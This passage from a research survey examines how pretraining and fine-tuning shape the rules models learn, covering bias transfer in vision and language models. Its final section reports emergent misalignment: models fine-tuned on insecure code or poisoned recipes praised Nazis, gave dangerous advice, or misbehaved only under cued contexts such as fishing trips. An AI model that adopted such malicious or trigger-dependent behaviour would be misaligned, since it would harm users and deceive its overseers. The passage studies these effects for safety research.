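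Many developers also avoid changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and trains only two narrow matrices, whose product is added to it. For a model with 7 billion weights, the narrow matrices can contain about 1% as many, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The survey reports that LoRA models keep more of their performance outside the target domain than fully fine-tuned models, but do much worse on target tasks such as programming and school mathematics.

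Smaller experiments agree that LoRA disturbs the original model less:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning during reinforcement learning, and left the embedding and output layers untouched.
- *Mellow* (2025) adapted a language model with 135 million weights to audio. The LoRA version could still say what colour the sky is, and the fully fine-tuned version could not, although it did better on most audio tasks.
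- The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA changes a model's word probabilities less during instruction tuning, and that it is more sensitive to the learning rate.

That sensitivity affects comparisons between fine-tuning methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts. Once both methods had well-chosen learning rates, LoRA averaged 84.45% held-out accuracy over 15 seeds and full fine-tuning averaged 84.07%. Methods that change a network very differently can therefore reach nearly the same held-out accuracy.

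A fine-tuned model can remember the colour of the sky without following the intended rule on a new task. Andreassen and colleagues' network kept most of its ImageNet knowledge but not its robustness, and a LoRA model could do the same. The evidence on weight averaging in language models is similarly limited. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaging Gemma-2-2B with its fine-tuned version increased the number of competition mathematics problems solved over several attempts. This shows that averaging preserves variety in a model's answers, but the experiment did not test whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

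### Whether the features had settled the rule

The CLIP results best support the view that pretraining had already resolved the underspecification. Before fine-tuning, CLIP could already classify images with high effective robustness, and training on ImageNet removed much of that robustness. Kumar and colleagues' probes also support this view, since frozen features did better than fine-tuned ones on most large distribution shifts.

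But fine-tuning the head alone can also remove robustness. Andreassen and colleagues published the line that relates ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy for ordinary models. Measured against that line, the CLIP models in the table have an effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 of 5.8 points for the zero-shot model, 0.3 with only the final layer fine-tuned, and about zero with all layers fine-tuned. The second model's features did not change, so distortion cannot explain its loss. The same features evidently allowed both a more robust head and a less robust one, and training on ImageNet led to the less robust one.

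On other shifts, changes to the features caused most of the accuracy loss. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 1.6 points when the final layer changed and by another 10.7 when the rest of the network changed. On ImageNet-R, the two losses were 3.7 and 5.5 points. The main cause of the loss therefore depends on the shift, even for a single checkpoint.

Kumar and colleagues' theory cannot show which of the two views is right, because its assumptions already favour one of them. It compares probing with fine-tuning only when the training inputs span more directions than there are features. If pretraining had supplied a feature for the background as well as one for the object, a probe starting from zero would weight the two equally, as logistic regression did from the same start, and could not classify (1, −1). The features would be undistorted, but they would not determine which rule the head learns.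 Real networks often compute both kinds of feature, as the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds showed. This is also consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that neither probing first nor a zero-shot head helped their models against a spurious tint.

The distance a model's weights move in fine-tuning also does not show whether its pretrained features were damaged. Among Yang and Park's 278 small models, those whose weights changed most tended to generalize worst (a correlation of −0.40). Damage from fine-tuning would produce that pattern, but so would a poor pretrained representation that fine-tuning had to rebuild. Yang and Park favour the second explanation, and their copying experiments support it. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), deliberately changing one aspect of how vision transformers distribute attention left their effective robustness about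 the same, so a visible change inside a network need not affect which rule it follows.

Differences between fine-tuning seeds are just as ambiguous. The 100 copies of BERT that diverged on HANS all started from the same features with different random heads. The features may have been compatible with several rules, with the head determining which one each copy learned. Or the head may have distorted features that favoured the right rule, as in the example where changing only the starting head moved the score from 2.2 to −2.2. Repeating the experiment with probed heads would help separate these explanations, because probing from the same features gives nearly the same head each time. If the copies then agreed on the syntactic rule, distortion would be the more likely cause. If they all followed word overlap, MNLI rather than the features had determined the rule.

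## Biases that pretraining passes on

Fine-tuning can damage a correct preference learned in pretraining, and it can also leave a wrong one in place. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) calls the second problem bias transfer, in which a model learns to prefer a spurious feature during pretraining and still prefers it after fine-tuning on data that do not contain this bias.

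A model can also acquire a bias in fine-tuning, as BERT did when it learned the word-overlap rule from MNLI. Researchers can't tell from the finished model's behavior which stage introduced the bias, so they have to vary the two stages separately. If they fine-tune a biased and an unbiased checkpoint on the same data, any lasting difference between the models comes from pretraining. Training a model from scratch on those data shows which biases the data alone produce. Fine-tuning each checkpoint on two different datasets measures both influences at once.

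In the linear model, a bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning if it concerns something that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Suppose we add a third number to the description of each picture, which is 1 if the picture contains a chain-link fence and 0 otherwise, and pretraining has left weights of (0, 0, −4). Fine-tuning on pictures without fences ends at (1.10, 1.10, −4). The model then gives the label +1 a probability of 90% at (1, 1, 0), but only 14% at (1, 1, 1), where the picture also has a fence. The held-out pictures have no fences either, so held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem. If half of the fine-tuning pictures had fences, regardless of label, training would bring the third weight to zero from any starting value.

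### Yellow squares, people and fences

Salman and colleagues planted a bias in ImageNet by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs and leaving the labels unchanged. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result and fine-tuned it on other image datasets without squares. Then they measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test picture made the model misclassify it, and compared this with a model pretrained on the unmarked ImageNet.

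The square caused more errors after pretraining on the marked images, across a range of fine-tuning datasets. The effect was strong when the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only a new final one, and weaker when they trained the whole network. ResNet-18 may be unusually susceptible. Under full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, every other architecture the team tested was less affected by the square.

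Marking more dogs made the pretrained model more sensitive to the square, but after fine-tuning there was no clear relationship between the number of marked dogs and the number of errors. A developer therefore can't use the strength of a bias in a checkpoint to predict how much of it will remain after fine-tuning.

Salman and colleagues then put squares at random on fine-tuning images of every class, so that the square did not predict the class. Fine-tuning the whole model on these images removed the bias. Training only the final layer did not remove it entirely, probably because the frozen features mixed the square with useful information, and a new final layer cannot separate the two by reweighting those features.

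Natural biases behaved similarly when the fine-tuning data contained no information about them. In one experiment, a model was pretrained to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. It remained highly sensitive to people after fine-tuning on 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people, whether the researchers fine-tuned one layer or all of them.

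In another experiment, a model had to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA's celebrity portraits. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures of women, half of them old, the model still tended to label men as old. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a CLIP model only on women, but it generalized well to men, so the outcome depends on the checkpoint.

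Adding men to the fine-tuning data did not fully solve the problem. Even with 2,500 pictures for each combination of age and gender, the model with biased pretraining remained more sensitive to gender than one with balanced pretraining, including after full fine-tuning. Underspecification is a harder explanation to support here, because gender does not help to predict age in balanced data, so a predictor that relies on it should have lower held-out accuracy. The more likely cause is limited data and training. A large network can fit 10,000 pictures without discarding all the features it used before, and age and gender share many visual cues.

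These experiments all deliberately exaggerate a bias. To find out whether ordinary pretraining passes on biases, Salman and colleagues looked for features that the standard ImageNet model associates with a class and that are easy to draw onto other pictures. A chain-like pattern pushes that model towards "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle pushes it towards "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class. When they drew the pattern or the circle on CIFAR-10 test pictures, the predictions of models fine-tuned from ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes, while those of models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not. They found the same with the fence pattern on pictures of birds, flowers, food and scenes. The pretrained and scratch-trained models may differ in held-out accuracy, so this is not a comparison of two equally good predictors, but it does show that the bias comes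 from pretraining.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much evidence it takes to remove an inherited bias. They created a biased checkpoint by pretraining a ResNet-50 to classify gender in CelebA. They also used three control checkpoints, one each for recognizing hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each checkpoint on 1,024 pictures to recognize one of 11 other attributes.

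They measure bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, where a false positive is a person the model wrongly labels as having the attribute. The gender checkpoint led to more bias than the most biased control for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven of the 11 attributes.

Models were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender. Inheritance also depended on the amount of data. The gender checkpoint and the control became equally biased at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. The networks trained from scratch were less biased but also less accurate until the researchers used all 130,000 pictures. Similarly, on HANS and PAWS, models needed more counterexamples when the intended feature was more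 difficult.

Wang and Russakovsky next tested the effect of the make-up of the fine-tuning data, which a developer can choose. In their test, 20% of the people with eyebags were women. They fine-tuned several public checkpoints on 1,024 pictures, varying this proportion. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random person with eyebags a higher score than a random person without them. The table shows the results for MoCo, a checkpoint pretrained without labels.

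| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, new pictures | Bias, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

The researchers reached the new proportions either by choosing different pictures or by reweighting the existing ones. Reweighting helps less but requires no additional data.

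On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, changing the fine-tuning data nearly removed a pretrained model's bias without lowering its AUC. The models learned to recognize chairs from 5,000 training pictures, and 20% of the chairs appeared with women. A model pretrained on the Places dataset had a higher AUC than MoCo (0.84 compared with 0.81) but more bias (−0.024 compared with −0.015). When 40% of the chairs in the fine-tuning data appeared with women, the Places model kept its AUC and its bias shrank to −0.002.

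Some of the bias that this method removes came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. When 20% of the people with eyebags are women, using gender helps a model fit the fine-tuning data, so −0.46 combines inherited and newly learned bias. Only the comparison between the gender checkpoint and the controls separates the two. The method works on both, which is convenient for a developer but gives less evidence about how persistent inherited bias is.

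Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, where pretraining omits one version of an object. Dollar Street is a geographically diverse set of household photographs, while COCO and ImageNet mostly show richer countries. The researchers fine-tuned on 128 pictures of 15 kinds of object, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, and tested on Dollar Street. A checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on GeoDE, a dataset built to be geographically diverse. When 20% of the pictures came from Dollar Street, about 13 more than before, the ImageNet checkpoint scored 21.7%.

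A small change in the fine-tuning data thus mattered more than a better choice of pretraining data. Both models were still very poor, however, since a prediction counted as correct if the object was among the model's top five guesses. (Five random guesses among 15 objects would include the right one a third of the time, so the models presumably chose from a longer list of labels.)

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their conclusion and that of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. This fits the yellow-square bias, which de-biased data removed only under full fine-tuning, but not the old and young faces, where some bias survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. That bias may have survived because Salman and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned on the same task, so the checkpoint had already learned to use gender as evidence of age. Wang and Russakovsky's biased checkpoint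 had learned to recognize gender but not to associate it with eyebags, so fine-tuning had less bias to remove.

### Models used without fine-tuning

When a user applies a pretrained model directly, no task data contradict what it learned, so its preferences come from pretraining, any general instruction tuning and the wording of the prompt.

CounterAnimal, a dataset that Wang and co-authors published in 2024, tests whether CLIP relies on the background when it classifies animals. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset contains photographs from 45 ImageNet animal classes, split into photographs with common backgrounds and photographs with uncommon ones. CLIP classified the animals reasonably well against common backgrounds and significantly worse against uncommon ones, which Wang and co-authors took as evidence that it relies partly on the background.

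Critics dispute how much of the gap the background explains. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on spurious backgrounds cannot be its only cause. In a passage that appears to be about the same dataset, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) objects that the dataset's creators identified the backgrounds by looking at images on which CLIP did badly, and that the dataset contains duplicates and pictures with no visible animal. Selecting backgrounds this way would guarantee some gap for CLIP, because it would also pick out backgrounds that happen to appear with blurred or distant animals.

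Pictures with artificially swapped backgrounds, such as those in Waterbirds, avoid that objection. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds without fine-tuning. CLIP recognized 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of the landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. After pretraining on 400 million captioned images, it was still clearly more accurate when the background matched the bird. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that CLIP correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on a beach when it had to distinguish spiders from crabs, and concludes that pretraining gave CLIP both stable features and shortcuts.

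*From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better. But CLIP did much worse than those classifiers on ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and on pictures that contain writing.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures. Since no one can list all the correlations in web-scale training data, they started from the 11,225 of 55,911 benchmark questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious feature. It selected 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In one kind of error, the model infers rain from an open umbrella even though the sun is visible.

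For each of these cases, the team generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 correlations.

None of the 15 models tested beat random guessing on the original 124 questions. The best two scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Part of this gap comes from selection, because GPT-4o had answered all 124 questions wrong and models with similar training data probably make similar mistakes. The test with and without the feature is stronger evidence that the correlations matter, though its cases were also selected using the models' performance. The results show that many models share these errors, but not how common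 the errors are.

Changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, while warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the 124 questions from 16% to 42%. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on images of some of the correlations and tested them on held-out ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the held-out correlations before the slash and ordinary questions after it.

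| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2, 11 billion weights | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 73.4 | 35.2 / 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 71.2 | 34.4 / 79.8 |
| Generated images with a spurious feature | 80.0 / 56.8 | 78.4 / 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions and generated images | 71.2 / 64.7 | 64.8 / 74.5 |

Fine-tuning can thus make a model rely less on shortcuts that are absent from the fine-tuning data, provided the data contain enough other shortcuts. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general skill of ignoring shortcuts. But when the models were trained only on the generated images, their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 to 17 points. Shortcuts may carry information that helps with ordinary questions, so ignoring them lowers accuracy. Or the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is right on most ordinary questions but wrong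 on the generated images.

### Cognitive biases in language models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, applied the crossed design to language models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement known from human psychology. An example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Their test asks a model how much of a budget to allocate, and then asks again after first mentioning 74%. For most of the biases, the score is

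$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the neutral prompt, $a_2$ is the answer to the altered prompt, and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means the expected human bias. If the mention of 74% raises the allocation from 50% to 70%, the score is 0.29.

The researchers chose two pretrained models whose published instruction-tuned versions showed some opposite biases. OLMo-7B had been tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of dialogues, and T5-11B on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset separately with three seeds, for 12 models in total. To save computation, they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

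The fine-tuning seed alone changed some scores considerably. In three runs, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are), although its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 45% or 46% each time. On average, bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did. The table gives averages over three seeds for three of the clearer cases.

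| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the wording of a choice changes the decision) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (believability matters more than logic), valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion (losses count more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias depend mainly on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends mainly on the instruction data. To find out which matters more overall, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and grouped the 12 points first by pretrained model and then by instruction data. They rated each grouping by its silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the groups overlap completely.

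Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels also scored 0.104. With scores for thousands of individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, the first three groupings scored 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006 respectively, and the algorithm's groups matched the pretrained models with two exceptions.

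Pretraining consistently explains more of the variation between the models than the instruction data do, but most of the variation comes from neither. When each model is represented by one score per bias, two models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 apart, and two with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. This comparison doesn't isolate which part of pretraining matters, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size, training text and training task.

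LoRA and the smaller Flan set may have exaggerated the influence of pretraining, since both limit how much fine-tuning can change a model. The original T5 model, which its developers had fully fine-tuned on Flan, scored 0.90 on in-group bias, while the three LoRA versions averaged 0.19. As a check, Itzhak and colleagues examined six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had released. Grouping these by pretrained model scored 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This agrees with the main result, although the sample was small and the training recipes were not controlled.

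Belief bias also shows that a checkpoint can pass on a bias it does not display. Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on valid arguments (0.04 and −0.03). After tuning, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, regardless of the instruction dataset. Pretraining determined the direction of the bias, but the bias appeared only after fine-tuning, so a developer who audits only the checkpoint would miss it. Similarly, the stereotypes that D'Amour and colleagues measured depended on the pretraining seed, and the effects of insecure-code training depended on the checkpoint. Fine-tuning therefore generally interacts with tendencies the checkpoint already has.

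### Associations behind confident false answers

Some inherited associations lead models to state falsehoods with confidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, 2025) studied such associations using 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers pretrained language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights on descriptions of 10,000 of the people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about 5,000 of those people.

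The fine-tuning data also contained questions about unknown people, for which the right answer was "I don't know". As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Larger models did no better. Methods for detecting false answers from a model's confidence or internal activations also failed more often, because a model assigns as much confidence to a birthplace it inferred from a surname as to a fact it memorized.

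The experiment does not cleanly isolate bias transfer, because the fine-tuning questions concern people from the pretraining data, whose surnames carry the same correlation. Both stages teach the association, and the refusal examples contradict it only for unknown people. The association is also informative, since a guess based on a surname is right at least 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9. The models failed to distinguish a reliable guess from knowledge, and the experiment does not show how quickly fine-tuning without the correlation would weaken the association.

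Wang and colleagues also tested released models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on factual questions from SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the names in a question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names occurred together more often, the models gave wrong answers more confidently and more consistently across ten attempts. This evidence is correlational, and names that often occur together may differ in other ways, such as how well known they are, but it is consistent with the controlled experiment.

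### When the fine-tuning data are enough

Most of these results depend on how much information the fine-tuning data contain about the inherited feature. ImageNet's fence pattern survived because CIFAR-10 contains no information about fences. Eyebags required thousands of pictures, and earrings required a few hundred. Instruction data probably contain little about anchoring or framing, which would explain why the pretrained model mattered more than the choice between Tulu-2 and Flan.

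Research on social biases in language models similarly emphasises downstream data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes from pretraining carry over into a fine-tuned model's behaviour. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning dataset is more promising. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) likewise attributes the link between bias in a pretrained model and in its fine-tuned version mainly to the fine-tuning dataset, and reports that fine-tuning partly overwrites the original bias.

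Neither result makes pretraining irrelevant. Steed and colleagues also found that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect when the model was pretrained. This seems to conflict with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that small changes to image data worked well. The results may differ because the image models had to learn the link between gender and eyebags largely from the fine-tuning pictures, whereas a language model's pretraining text already contains a great deal about the groups in question.

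Developers can also try to reduce bias between pretraining and fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tunes a model on one task with a penalty for bias, then replaces its final layer and fine-tunes it normally on another task. Its tests cover hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* cites evidence that this kind of intermediate step can reduce bias in later tasks, but concludes that debiasing a model's representations before fine-tuning does little to reduce harm downstream.

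Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove the event names that trigger inherited associations, leaving the associations themselves in the model. They test this on logic and causal-reasoning puzzles, where a model may answer from what it has read about smoking and lung cancer instead of from the stated premises. A separate language model replaces each event with a randomly chosen capital letter in the fine-tuning data and in later questions. The random letters prevent the model from relying on old associations or forming new ones. With 100 fine-tuning examples, models with about 3 billion weights outperformed ordinarily fine-tuned models and some larger models on both familiar and shifted puzzles.

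The method works because Gui and Ji know in advance that the names of the events don't affect the answer. They cite a proof that no method can generalize to shifted data without additional information of this kind. The fine-tuned model also keeps its old associations, so it may still answer based on them when a user asks a question in ordinary words, without the replacement step.

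## What language models infer from narrow fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot often has examples of only one kind of request. This leaves the task unusually underspecified, and the model's behaviour on all other requests has to come from its earlier training.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their training set as 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The users did not ask for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. After fine-tuning on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and answered factual questions falsely in conversations unrelated to programming.

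Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the narrow rule, the model writes insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behaves as before. Under the general rule, it acts as a malicious assistant on every request. Both rules predict insecure code on held-out coding requests, so unrelated questions serve as the stress test.

Betley and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. The 20% figure overstates the typical rate because the researchers had picked those eight questions for showing interesting behaviour.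 *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. A second control kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure examples for a computer security course, and broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly the same as in the original vulnerable-code dataset, so the general rule the model learned depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

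Later experiments complicate this control. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model did not misbehave under that prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) likewise found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts contained cues from the educational training prompts. The educational framing therefore made the misbehaviour conditional on a context that the standard questions lack.

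### Why the general rule may be easier to learn

Nothing in the insecure-code data favours the general rule, so the tendency to learn it must come from the model or the training procedure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

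A linear model shows how efficiency could favour the general rule, if an efficient solution is one that fits the data with a small change to the weights. Suppose a score measures how far fine-tuning tilts the language model towards harmful output. The score depends on a general feature, which is 3 on every prompt, and a coding feature, which is 1 on coding prompts and 0 on others. Fine-tuning must produce a score of 1 on coding prompts.

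| Change in the two weights (general, coding) | Tilt on coding prompts | Tilt on other prompts | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the narrow rule | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.33, 0), the general rule | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (0.3, 0.1), gradient descent from zero | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Gradient descent on the squared error finds the smallest change that fits the training data, so nine tenths of the tilt spreads to prompts absent from training. If the values were instead 1 for the general feature and 3 for the coding feature, only a tenth would spread. The size of each feature represents what earlier training contributed, as the learning speeds did in the diagonal networks of Anguita and colleagues.

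The account requires a general feature that exists before fine-tuning and affects responses to many kinds of request. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Amplifying one feature, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

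Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. The resulting models became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written answers. The researchers infer that this behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Nadaf extracted such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran identical responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the responses were the same, the difference between the activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf computed a four-dimensional subspace from these differences in each of four unrelated domains. The overlap between subspaces from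 different domains averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

Removing this subspace from the model's activations throughout a narrow fine-tuning run lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona direction to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model, so it is unclear whether the structure comes from pretraining or from instruction tuning.

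Nadaf gives two reasons why narrow fine-tuning might change a general feature of a model. Fine-tuning may revise the model's estimate of what kind of author it is imitating, or broad misbehaviour may be a by-product of gradients that happen to affect many behaviours. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four domains increased broad misalignment, which favours the first explanation, since carelessness in several fields is stronger evidence about an author. However, that explanation also predicts that the loss should be flat along persona directions if the persona is free to move, and the loss curved about seven times as steeply along them as along random directions.

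### Whether a narrow solution exists

If no predictor could fit the insecure code without being generally misaligned, the cause would be the model class, not underspecification. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score. As they increased the number of test samples, the largest such difference in alignment score shrank to almost nothing. In most of their experiments, misalignment also increased as training loss fell.

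The search varied only how training reached a low loss on the same data. None of the schedules rewarded good behaviour on other prompts, so all the runs may have been biased toward the general solution.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can produce predictors close to the narrow rule. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved several checkpoints during training. They measured misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had acquired at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill without detectable misalignment. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired all of the skill by step 8 of 40. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints are not available, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of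 the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The two results are compatible if a model learns to write insecure code early and then lowers its loss further by adopting the general rule. Continued training here moved models away from the intended rule, whereas in Tu and colleagues' experiments, training BERT after held-out accuracy levelled off moved it towards the intended rule on HANS.

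Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it with both fine-tuning seeds in only two of the 12 open models. In three others, it appeared with one seed and not the other. So the same data led to different rules in different starting models, and sometimes in the same model with different seeds. Similarly, successive OLMo3 checkpoints responded in opposite directions to insecure code.

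These differences fit a second explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and older behaviour returns. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), although Schreiber and Goldstein caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion cannot be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version even though it had never undergone safety training.

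The way misalignment is measured is another source of doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few aligned examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers, and that this rate does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the educational code led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and the ordinary insecure code 1.8% to 5.2%, the reverse of the original finding.

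### Adding ordinary conversations

In the linear example, adding a few ordinary conversations would leave only the narrow rule consistent with all the data, because those conversations require a tilt of zero on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with helpful answers to general questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2%.

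The models trained on the mixture also misbehaved when they were not writing code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the same GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time and the GPT-4.1 models 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. A question in this format resembles the coding prompts, so in the linear example it would activate the coding feature and acquire some of the tilt. But the linear example has only one kind of harm, and these models misbehaved in more serious ways than writing insecure code.

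A second experiment used 6,000 recipes. Every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other dish was harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user in the question was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes contradicted a general rule of giving harmful answers, and the model learned a rule that depends on whether the sea or fish are mentioned. Harmless data therefore provide counterexamples only for the contexts they cover.

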